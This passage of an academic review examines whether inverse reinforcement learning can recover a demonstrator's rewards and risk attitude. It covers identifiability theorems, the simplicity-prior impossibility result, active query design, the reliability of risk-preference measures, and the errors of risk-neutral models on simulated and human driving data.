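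Cheng and colleagues' result is consistent with the example of Anna and Beth, because their agent accepts the probabilities that the learner sets and so has no private belief for the learner to confuse with her risk attitude. The finite list is a further restriction, which they adopt for simplicity. They expect a well-chosen list to come close to the truth even if the truth is not on it, but leave a full analysis of that error to later work.

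### When the planner is known

The planner turns reward into behaviour. It includes any biases and, in most treatments, the risk attitude. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what an observer who knows the planner completely can infer about the reward from behaviour. Their demonstrator is risk-neutral and follows the maximum causal entropy model, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for random choices. The observer knows $\lambda$, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the exact policy $\pi$.

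This is still not enough. Choose any number $v(s)$ for every state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward then has $v$ as its value function and $\pi$ as its optimal policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Choice probabilities alone do not determine the rewards, because a state with $k$ actions has $k$ rewards but only $k - 1$ independent choice probabilities. This leaves one free number per state.

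In the driving example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the direct road leads to a "crashed" state with probability 0.1. The driver can reach this state only by the direct road and passes through it once. Lowering the reward there by 60 and raising the immediate reward for choosing the direct road by $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 60 = 5.4$ leaves her expected return unchanged, so she behaves as before. The observer therefore cannot distinguish the original rewards from rewards under which she dislikes crashing more and enjoys the direct road more.

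The formula extends to a demonstrator who applies a coherent risk measure at every step. Replacing the average over next states with the lowest expected value over her envelope again gives a reward that explains $\pi$. For a driver who uses CVaR at level 0.5, the compensating bonus for the direct road becomes $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 60 = 10.8$, if crashing was already the worst outcome. So in a single environment, with no restriction on the reward, every nested coherent risk measure fits every such policy. The simplest case is $v = 0$, which gives $f = \lambda \log \pi$. This driver cares only about which road she takes, not what happens afterwards, so risk has no effect on her. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

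Later work has generalised the basic result, but the ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that rewards for state-action pairs remain ambiguous in this way however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to general state and action spaces, and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the optimal policy never goes.

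Cao and colleagues show that if an observer sees policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, at most one reward explains both policies, up to an added constant. The two environments give one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, so ordinary differences between the environments are usually enough to identify the reward. If they are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related 2022 proof that, with linearly independent transition matrices, an inferred reward can transfer to new environments even if the data do not fully identify it.

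A deadline can substitute for a second environment. If the reward does not change over time, the demonstrator's last action depends on the immediate reward and a final payoff that the observer knows, while her earlier actions also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that her choices at every stage then determine the reward up to a constant, provided that she can reach every state and that her actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state. In a deterministic environment where she can also stay in her starting state, the deadline needs to be only one step longer than the distance to the farthest state.

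These theorems assume that the observer has the right planner. If no reward explains both policies, the observer can infer that the planner is wrong, but a wrong planner may still fit both. When a safe trip has zero cost and the crash probability is at most $\alpha$, CVaR is the expected cost divided by $\alpha$. A driver with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a crash cost of 60 therefore behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver with a crash cost of 120, whether the crash probability is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. An observer who assumed risk neutrality could study all these roads and become confident of the wrong cost. The two models differ only at crash probabilities above 0.5, which are unrealistically high. At 0.6, for example, the cautious driver's CVaR is 60, while the risk-neutral model gives an expected cost of 72.

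A known bias can make the reward easier to infer. In an example in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward weights are, so its move reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent accepts the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it prefers. Extreme caution should have the opposite effect, since a driver who always avoids the worst case reveals little about what she would have gained by taking a risk.

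### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing about the planner cannot identify the reward. The planner could be one that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it is given, so every reward is compatible with the behaviour.

The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that a preference for simple explanations would exclude it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. From the policy, a few short instructions construct three degenerate explanations:

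- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

In any reasonable programming language, the descriptions of these pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length. The true explanation may well be longer, since it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

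Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and reward explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the negated reward, which take only a few more instructions to specify. The driver who takes the detour might want to crash but consistently choose what she thinks is the worst way to do it, and acting on that reward on her behalf would be disastrous.

The methods in the table exclude some of these explanations. Monotonicity excludes the reversed planner, since a demonstrator with a coherent risk measure cannot prefer an option that is worse in every case. Increasing value functions and utilities also exclude it. The greedy explanation is harder to exclude. It is essentially the reward $\lambda \log \pi$ again, and it fits any risk attitude unless the observer limits the reward to features such as travel time and damage. Armstrong and Mindermann call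 assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something or making a mistake.

This matters in practice because an observer may respect a driver's caution as part of what she wants, or correct it as an error in pursuing what she wants. People themselves disagree about whether such risk attitudes are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people what it was rational to choose in Allais's lotteries. Participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

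### What modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few assumptions about the planner and reward, enough data will settle the rest. Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the reward. In one version, they knew the rewards for some tasks and trained the network on those first. In the other, they knew none of the rewards and started from a network trained to plan optimally, assuming that people are roughly competent. Both versions assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

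The experiments used twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and two kinds with inconsistent time preferences, each with and without random noise. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward. Learning the planner from known rewards averaged about 90%. Starting from an optimal planner averaged 86%, but the same method without that starting point scored 3%. The same type of network scored 67% when the demonstrator was assumed to be optimal and 80% when it was assumed to be Boltzmann.

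That last model nevertheless predicted behaviour best. When the walls of the grid moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions correctly 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. This is a small example of the impossibility result, because the network found a planner and reward that together fitted the behaviour well, even though the reward was nearly useless. Good predictions, even in new environments, are weak evidence that a method has found what the demonstrator wants.

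Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learned planners because the networks plan only approximately. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned ones. The exact planner scored 99% on the underconfident agent, although it wrongly assumed that this agent was near-optimal. Such errors may look harmless in their grids because finding the best square is often enough to score well. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner scored as little as 9%, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 72%. The results therefore favour an exact model when its assumptions about noise are right, and a learned one when they are not.

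The assumption of known rewards was a large one, since it covered 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. A model that specifies the form of the risk attitude can need to assume far less. Suppose a driver uses CVaR at level 0.5 and believes that the road is dry, wet or icy with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Her envelope caps the probabilities of these outcomes at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The caps add up to 2, which is $1/\alpha$, so an observer who knew her whole envelope could calculate $\alpha = 0.5$ and then all three beliefs. This works for CVaR whenever the demonstrator gives every outcome a probability below $\alpha$. It fails for Anna and Beth because a safe trip is so likely that its cap has no effect. The observer also needs to see, for each outcome, decisions in which that outcome is the worst.

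For Beth, a question about money might be enough. Suppose she is offered insurance against a loss of 60 and agrees that the chance of the loss is 10%. If she is willing to pay up to 24, her level is 0.25. On the road she acts as if the crash probability could be as high as 0.2, so at that level she must believe it is 0.05. This inference assumes she is equally cautious about money and driving. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may rely on different rules of thumb in different kinds of tasks. If Beth were bolder with money and would pay only 12, the observer would put her level at 0.5 and her belief at 0.1, and would mistake her for Anna.

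## Which further questions or environments narrow the answer?

The insurance question is useful because it offers Beth a choice that never comes up on the road. Passive demonstrations often lack such choices. Suppose a driver who makes no mistakes faces the same two roads every morning. The detour costs 10, and the direct road has a 10% chance of a crash costing 60. She takes the detour at any CVaR level below 0.6, so an observer learns no more about her level from a year of commuting than from the first morning. If the detour cost less than 6 or more than 60, the observer would learn nothing about her level even from the first morning, because drivers at every level would make the same choice. A learner who can change the environment, or ask about an imaginary one, can look for choices where the remaining candidates predict different decisions.

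### Varying the price of the detour

Suppose the observer knows that a crash costs the driver 60, and the driver knows and accepts that its probability is 0.1. The direct road's CVaR is then $6/\alpha$ for levels between 0.1 and 1. As the price of the detour rises from 6, she keeps taking it until the price $d^*$ equals the risk she assigns to the direct road, so

$$\alpha = \frac{6}{d^*}.$$

A switch at 12 means a level of 0.5, and a switch at 24 means 0.25. These levels depend on outside information about the probability of a crash and its cost to her. If she believed the crash probability was 0.05, a switch at 12 would mean a level of 0.25. If a crash cost her 120, the same switch would mean she was risk-neutral.

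The observer can find the switching point quickly by choosing each price so that the answer halves the range of possible levels. For a driver with a level of 0.5, the first four questions go as follows.

| Price of the detour | Her choice | Levels still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.9 | Detour | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| 18.5 | Direct road | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 13.7 | Direct road | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| 12.15 | Direct road | 0.49 to 0.55 |

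Three more questions would narrow the range to less than 0.01. Drivers with levels of 0.1 or below all switch at 60, so the observer can tell them apart only if the crash is rarer.

This search depends on consistent answers. If the driver mistakenly takes the direct road on the first question, the observer considers only levels above 0.55. Her later correct answers can then lower the estimate only to 0.55. Mistakes also become more likely as the search goes on, because the two roads become almost equally bad for her. Under a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$, she answers the fourth question correctly only 54% of the time.

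A single switching price also cannot show that CVaR is the right model, since any price from 6 to 60 fits some CVaR level. A driver with exponential utility and $\lambda \approx 0.025$ also switches at 12. Doubling the cost of a crash to 120 separates the two models, because the CVaR driver then switches at 24 and the exponential one at about 43.

Doubling the stakes does not distinguish the first driver from a third, who gives equal weight to the expected cost and to CVaR at level 1/3. Her risk measure is coherent, so her switching price also goes from 12 to 24. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the crash probability instead. At a probability of 0.4, with the crash cost back at 60, the first driver switches at 48 and the third at 42. For any distortion riskmetric with $h(1) = 1$, meaning that the risk of a sure cost equals the cost itself, the switching price at crash probability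 $p$ is $60\,h(p)$. The observer could therefore trace $h$ by repeating the search at different probabilities.

### Choosing questions from a list of candidates

The method of Cheng and colleagues also works when the learner does not know the costs and so cannot simply set a price. The learner chooses how likely each outcome is under each action, and sees which action the agent takes. The agent's risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels,

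$$\rho_\mu(Z) = \int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\, \mu(d\alpha),$$

where the weights $\mu$ add up to 1. The literature calls these spectral risk measures. They are all coherent, and they include the expected cost. Each candidate on the learner's finite list combines a cost function with a set of weights.

For any two candidates, there is an environment in which they imply different actions, and the actions still differ if the environment's probabilities change slightly. A learner that draws environments at random therefore keeps finding ones that distinguish the candidates, and eventually becomes certain of the right candidate.

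The same holds for decisions without a final date. The agent now has a discount factor $r$, also unknown, and values each state by

$$V(x) = C(x) + r \min_a \rho_\mu\big(V(X')\big),$$

where $C(x)$ is the cost of the current state and $X'$ is the next state. This is a nested risk measure, like the one Singh and colleagues use for several decisions. The learner chooses all the transition probabilities and sees what the agent would do in every state. On a real road, physics fixes most of the transitions, and Cheng and colleagues leave the case of limited control to future work.

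The learner scores each candidate by regret, the amount by which the observed action's risk exceeds the lowest available risk according to that candidate. If $\Phi_n(\ell)$ is the regret of candidate $\ell$ in round $n$, its probability after $N$ rounds is

$$Q_N(\ell) \propto \exp\Big(-k \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi_n(\ell)\Big),$$

where $k$ sets how fast the learner updates. Suppose the only candidates are CVaR at level 0.5 and risk neutrality, and the driver takes the detour at a price of 10. The first candidate has no regret. The second has a regret of $10 - 6 = 4$, or about 0.07 once the costs run from 0 to 1. With $k = 4$, the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 57%.

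The next question should be one for which the leading candidates imply very different answers. One rule takes the two most probable candidates, computes the regret of each one's best action under the other, and picks the environment where the product of the two regrets is largest. For the two candidates above, that product at a detour price of $d$ is $(d-6)(12-d)$, so the best price is 9. A second rule averages the product over pairs of candidates sampled by current probability, which helps early on, when the true candidate may not be one of the leading two.

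Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on simulated agents, with 36 candidate combinations of three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three weights for mixing CVaR with the expected cost. The cost functions assigned 0, 0.5 and 1 to three outcomes in different orders. In each of 25 runs, the learner chose from 500 random environments with two actions. Choosing environments at random took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the agent, and both rules were much faster. Learning was slower for decisions without a final date, where the second rule gave less variable results.

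The learner needs fewer than 5,000 answers. The simulated agent makes no mistakes and is on the list, so one answer with positive regret is enough to rule a candidate out. The learner instead lowers the candidate's probability gradually, and by very little when the regret is small. Raising $k$ speeds this up. Cheng and colleagues warn that too high a value can favour the wrong candidate, but in their model this can happen only if the agent makes mistakes or is not on the list.

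Another test used an agent whose CVaR parameter, 0.24, was not on the learner's list. The 21 candidates were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, so 0.24 was exactly halfway between two of them. With the second rule, the learner still became confident of a single candidate. The error was small in this case, but the result shows that near-certainty about one candidate is no evidence that the list contains the true value.

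When the costs are known, a single question can be enough to tell $L$ candidate risk measures apart. Cheng and colleagues construct one with $L$ options and $2L + 1$ possible losses, in which a different option is best under each candidate. In practice they use two options, because more would make the computation harder and might lead people to make mistakes.

Liu and colleagues adapt the first rule to people who sometimes answer against their own preferences. In simulations with 19 candidates and questions based on 100 stocks, the learner could roughly identify the right candidate in about 100 questions, even when only 60% of answers matched the simulated person's preferences. When the simulated person judged losses by the worst 5% of cases, which was not among the candidates, the learner settled on the candidate that used the worst 10%.

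These simulations are better evidence for the method's speed than its convergence theorem is. The theorem's bound relies on the questions the learner picks at random, which were 1% of the total here. With these settings and 60% consistent answers, the bound becomes informative only after trillions of questions. Liu and colleagues also prove that as two candidates' distortion functions get closer, a question's power to separate them shrinks with the square of the distance. They therefore recommend a list of well-separated candidates, though a hundred questions would still be a lot to ask of an investor.

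### Designing the demonstrations

A learner can also choose the situations in which a demonstrator acts. This would help on the icy road, where more trips at the same costs never reveal the lower end of the driver's envelope. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the half-space method, in which each demonstration removes part of the outer bound on the envelope.

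The direction of a cut depends on the observed action's cost under each possible disturbance. With three disturbances, an action with costs of 0, 10 and 60 gives almost the same cut as one with costs of 0, 11 and 62, so the second is largely redundant. An action with costs of 60, 10 and 0 gives a cut in a very different direction. The cosine of the angle between the cost vectors is above 0.999 for the first pair, but only about 0.03 for the first and third actions. Chen and colleagues' learner samples disturbances at random, but favours those likely to produce a cut with a low cosine similarity to earlier ones.

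Chen and colleagues tested their active learning method on six random pairs of a system and a simulated expert, with 30 episodes of 100 steps. The estimated envelope converged faster and varied less than with passive demonstrations, but they give no overall figure for the demonstrations saved. They also applied the method to following another car in the CARLA driving simulator, but did not compare it with passive learning there. They acknowledge that the method assumes the expert's envelope stays fixed. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) also choose queries actively in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but by "risk" they mean the risk that the learner's policy will perform badly, not the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

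Recent work on designed environments has focused on rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a demonstrator who maximises expected reward plus a bonus of known size for random choices. Their learner first cycles through a fixed set of environments, then picks the one from which it would learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

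In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner using active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner skipped the initial cycle that the proof requires. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the demonstrator's aimless movement showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

Villin and colleagues also found that choosing environments gave no advantage when all of them revealed the same information, and proved that no selection rule can recover information that none of them reveals. The same limit applies to risk. For example, if every road has a crash probability below 0.5, a driver with a risk level of 0.5 behaves just like a risk-neutral driver who minds a crash twice as much. Asking the driver about an imaginary, more dangerous road can reveal the difference.

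*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) designs environments for comparisons instead of demonstrations. The learner samples several possible rewards from its current beliefs and works out the best robot path for each. It then chooses two of these paths and an environment that should make the person's comparison most informative. In a study of 25 people, six questions per task gave a median correlation between inferred and true rewards of 0.97 for carrying a cup over a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. Random paths in random environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference for the table task was not statistically significant.

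The participants also found the designed questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told them what to prefer, so that the inferred reward could be compared with a true one. The study therefore shows that people can answer such questions accurately, but not that the method would find their own preferences. It also did not involve risk attitudes, but a version for risk could sample possible attitudes along with possible rewards, and look for gambles where the samples predict different choices.

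### Do people have one risk attitude to find?

All these methods combine answers to different questions, which makes sense only if the same risk attitude shapes every answer. The detour question also assumes that a driver's answers about hypothetical prices predict what she does when driving. Psychologists and economists have long compared measures of risk preference, and their results suggest that one short test is a poor way to learn a person's risk attitude.

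Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk preference. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Insurance tasks, the kind proposed for Beth, were the least reliable behavioural tasks, at 0.21.

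By comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as the usual standard for a measure repeated after one or two weeks. If errors in different sessions are independent, an observer would have to average about twelve sessions of a task with a reliability of 0.25 to reach that standard. Asking more questions in one sitting might help less, because a person's mood or understanding of the task can affect all her answers that day.

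Different measures of risk preference also agree poorly. The average correlation was 0.17 overall and 0.20 between behavioural tasks, well below the usual minimum of 0.5 for measures of the same thing. Low reliability could explain much of the disagreement between behavioural tasks, since two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same attitude. It cannot explain the weak agreement between behavioural tasks and stated willingness to take risks, because their reliabilities would allow a correlation of about 0.39 and the observed correlations between types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, but that whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life mattered more.

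An observer should therefore be wary of inferring Beth's beliefs about the road from her answers about insurance. The evidence on driving is indirect, because the behavioural tasks in the meta-analysis were almost all financial, and most studies simply counted risky choices instead of fitting a risk measure. Answers may carry over better between similar tasks. In the maze experiment by Kwon and colleagues, parameters fitted to a person's moves in one maze helped to predict their moves in another, but both mazes used the same kinds of reward and the same stated probabilities.

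## How badly does a risk-neutral model misread a risk-averse demonstrator?

Risk attitudes are hard to measure, so researchers may assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. The model must then account for her caution in some other way, most obviously by assigning a lower reward to whatever she avoids.

### An inflated crash cost

The driver from the earlier example minimises CVaR at level 0.5 and takes the detour, at a cost of 10, to avoid a 10% chance of a crash that costs her 60. A risk-neutral learner that knows the crash probability must infer a crash cost of at least 100, which rules out the true cost.

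Now suppose the crash probability rises to 0.9 and the cost of the detour to 70. With any crash cost of 100 or more, the direct road has an expected cost of at least 90, so the learner predicts with certainty that she will take the detour. In fact she takes the direct road, because its CVaR for her is now 60. A machine that used the learner's model to choose roads on her behalf would take the detour, at a cost of 70, to avoid a loss that cannot exceed 60.

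The inflated crash cost can be harmless on less dangerous roads. If the learner varies the price of the detour, it observes her switch at 12 and infers a crash cost of 120. She behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver with that cost as long as the crash probability is at most 0.5.

Above that probability, her switching price stays at 60 while the learner's prediction keeps rising. At 0.9, the learner is wrong about every detour priced between 60 and 108. The error is largest when the outcome is certain. If she has already crashed and a garage offers to undo all the damage for 90, the learner would accept and she would refuse. The inflated cost also distorts comparisons between people. If a cautious driver and a bold one mind a crash equally, the learner still infers a cost of 120 for the cautious driver and 60 for the bold one.

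### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on data from ten people, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a commercial simulator. Every 1.5 seconds the car in front carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1, whatever the participant did. Participants were told to follow this "erratic driver" as closely as possible while staying behind and avoiding a collision. They knew the four manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for about a minute for training data and about another minute for test data.

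Both models treated the participant as a Boltzmann chooser who plans three seconds ahead, and both used the same six cost features: being too close or too far behind, difference in speed, jerky acceleration, sideways distance from the leader, and leaving the road. The risk-sensitive model also learned a risk envelope by the likelihood method described earlier, while the risk-neutral model used expected costs under the true probabilities. The error was the distance between the predicted and actual paths, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities and averaged over 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds each. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced this error.

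| Participant | Following distance | Speed relative to leader | Sideways position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

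The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten participants. If the models were equally good and the participants independent, that would happen about once in a thousand experiments. But the participants were not quite independent, because the leader repeated the same test sequence for everyone.

The risk-sensitive model's predictions improved most on the risk-neutral model's for Participant 2. This driver stayed about six car lengths (25 metres) behind the leader, and the fitted envelope put the probability of the leader braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. In one stretch where the gap fell below four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the participant braking, and the participant did brake. The risk-neutral model spread its probability over many paths, and those it rated most likely would have closed the gap further.

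The risk-neutral model did clearly better in four segments, all with the cars five or six lengths apart. In one, the participant sped up more than the risk-sensitive model had predicted. In two others, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about one 1.5-second stage too early. In the last, the participant braked harder than it predicted. Singh and colleagues point out that little was at stake in these segments, which is true for avoiding collisions. They attribute the errors to slight overfitting and say that more training data would narrow the envelope. A minute of driving does seem too little to fit this many parameters reliably.

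For participant 5, the errors fell by 13–14%, but the envelope is harder to interpret. It gives the leader's braking a very low probability and leaves a wide range for its acceleration. Singh and colleagues say this uncertainty about acceleration made the participant brake early to keep a safe distance. But in their cost function, a leader that accelerates leaves the follower too far behind, which should be a reason to speed up. The envelope may reflect some other habit of this driver.

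Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the fitted envelope showed no marked bias towards any manoeuvre. The two models matched this driver's distance and speed about equally well, as expected for someone close to risk-neutral.

The inferred cost weights show whether the risk-neutral model inflates costs in practice as it does on the two roads. Singh and colleagues give the four weights that matter most for distance and speed:

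| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Too far behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

Participant 5 fits the pattern. The weight on being too close, relative to the weight on being too far behind, is about seven times as large in the risk-neutral model as in the risk-sensitive one. Participant 2 does not fit it, since the risk-neutral model's weight on being too close is only half the risk-sensitive model's. But this feature is zero unless the cars are within 2.5 metres, where they almost touch, so its weight can have had little effect on someone who stayed 25 metres back. Participant 2's other weights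 are nearly the same in both models. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot replace a risk measure, and for participant 2 the improvement does seem to come from the envelope.

### Caution or a wrong guess about the leader?

An envelope can represent a mistaken belief as well as an attitude to risk. The risk-neutral baseline assumed that participants were indifferent to risk and acted on the true probabilities, which nobody had told them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting participants' beliefs about the leader rather than their attitudes to risk.

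Participant 2's envelope suggests that this happened. The true probability of braking, 0.3, lies outside the fitted range of 0.5 to 0.85. If a person knows the true probabilities and is only risk-averse, their envelope contains those probabilities, as every CVaR envelope does. Participant 2's fitted envelope even implies optimism about some bets. For example, a bet that costs 10 whenever the leader does anything except brake has a true expected cost of 7, but its risk under this envelope is at most 5. The fitted model therefore describes, at least in part, someone who overestimates the probability of braking.

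On the other hand, participants had some chance to learn the probability of braking. They saw roughly 40 manoeuvres in a minute, and someone who kept count would usually estimate it to within about 0.14. A belief of 0.5 or more would be a large error for a careful observer, but these participants were busy driving.

The sideways errors also suggest that the improvements did not come mainly from modelling caution. Singh and colleagues explain that most of the danger came from the leader's acceleration and braking, so modelling caution should have reduced errors in following distance more than sideways errors. They describe the sideways improvements as less significant, and the sideways errors were small in absolute terms, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres. But the average percentage improvement was as large sideways as in following distance, and participant 4, who was risk-neutral, showed a 12%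 improvement sideways and only 2.6% in following distance.

A better baseline would be a risk-neutral model that learns the participant's beliefs. It needs only three extra parameters, because the four probabilities add up to 1, and is equivalent to shrinking the envelope to a single point. Singh and colleagues did not test this model. Their experiment shows that assuming both risk neutrality and correct beliefs lowers accuracy by about 10%, but not how much of that loss comes from each assumption. They have published their data and code, so someone else could fit the missing model.

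### When the same choice depends on past winnings

Lazzati and Metelli avoided the problem of unknown beliefs by fully describing the game to their participants. They asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. At each step, a player can stay at the current level and collect its standard payment of €0, €30, €100 or €500. The player can instead collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or collect double with a one-in-five chance of dropping down. The questions covered 33 combinations of level, step and money already collected.

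A risk-neutral player ignores the money already collected, but ten of the 15 people gave answers that depended on it. Mistakes or indifference could explain this, though false beliefs about the odds cannot. For example, a player at the second-lowest level with two steps left has three options now, and whichever they pick, it is best to collect double on the last step. Staying put now gives €90 for certain. Collecting double now gives €120 with probability 0.8 and otherwise €60, an average of €108. Trying to move up now gives €200 with probability one third and otherwise €60, an average of about €106.70. A risk-neutral player would hardly care whether to collect double or try to move up, and might answer differently from one question to the next. The count of ten people does not measure how far their choices were from risk-neutral ones, or how much they would lose if a machine ignored the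 difference.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a change of reward function cannot in general reproduce this kind of behaviour. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that two such rewards, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order by their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$. Then

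$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a \quad \text{for some } b > 0.$$

An increasing utility function never changes the order of the returns. By the theorem, its values can be the returns of another reward only if the function is a straight line. The standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential, the quadratic and the logarithm, are curved, so their values cannot be the returns of another reward.

The value of a payment to someone with such a utility depends on what she has already won, and a Markovian reward cannot represent this dependence unless the state includes her winnings so far.

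The theorem covers every sequence, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the past rewards, so a Markovian reward can copy any utility. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the copy would stop working in a different one. They also show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. A risk-neutral learner can therefore explain everything a cautious demonstrator with such a policy does in one environment and still be wrong about the next, as in the example of the road with a 90% chance of a crash.

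### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one by comparing how the two rank policies by expected return. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect this ranking, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This gives 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

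If the choice between the two roads is the only decision, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The direct road has the lower average cost under the true costs, 6 against 10, but the risk-neutral learner infers a crash cost above 100, which favours the detour. However, the distance compares expected returns, and the driver does not choose by expected return. She prefers the detour, and the learner would choose it too. Whether the inferred cost is a serious error here therefore depends on whether her caution is a mistake or part of what she wants.

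Skalse and Abate state that errors in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are tolerable exactly when the demonstrator behaves like someone who fits the model but has a slightly different reward. A driver who uses CVaR at level 0.5 on ordinary roads acts like a risk-neutral driver with twice the crash penalty. She fails the condition because doubling the penalty is not a slight difference.

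Their results on beliefs are more negative. If the demonstrator's transition probabilities differ even slightly from the learner's, the distance is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, the point at which the normalised rewards are 60 degrees apart. The same holds for an error in the discount factor.

A tiny error can matter this much in, for example, a bet that pays 9,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1,000. The bet is worth zero on average, but someone who believes the probability is 0.101 values it at 10 and prefers it to a sure 5. A learner that assumes she believes the true probability of 0.1 concludes that the bet's outcomes are worth at least 5 on average, and so ranks the bet and the sure 5 in the wrong order.

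Such cases occur only when large gains and losses almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may exclude them. Limiting the reward to a short list of driving features might do this, but the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that opposite preferences can produce nearly identical behaviour in every behavioural model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. With $\beta = 1$ in that model, a driver who finds one road better by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would take it 49.75% of the time, and an observer would need tens of thousands of trips to tell the difference. All these results are worst-case. They rule out a general guarantee, but do not establish how large the error is for a typical cautious driver with strong preferences.

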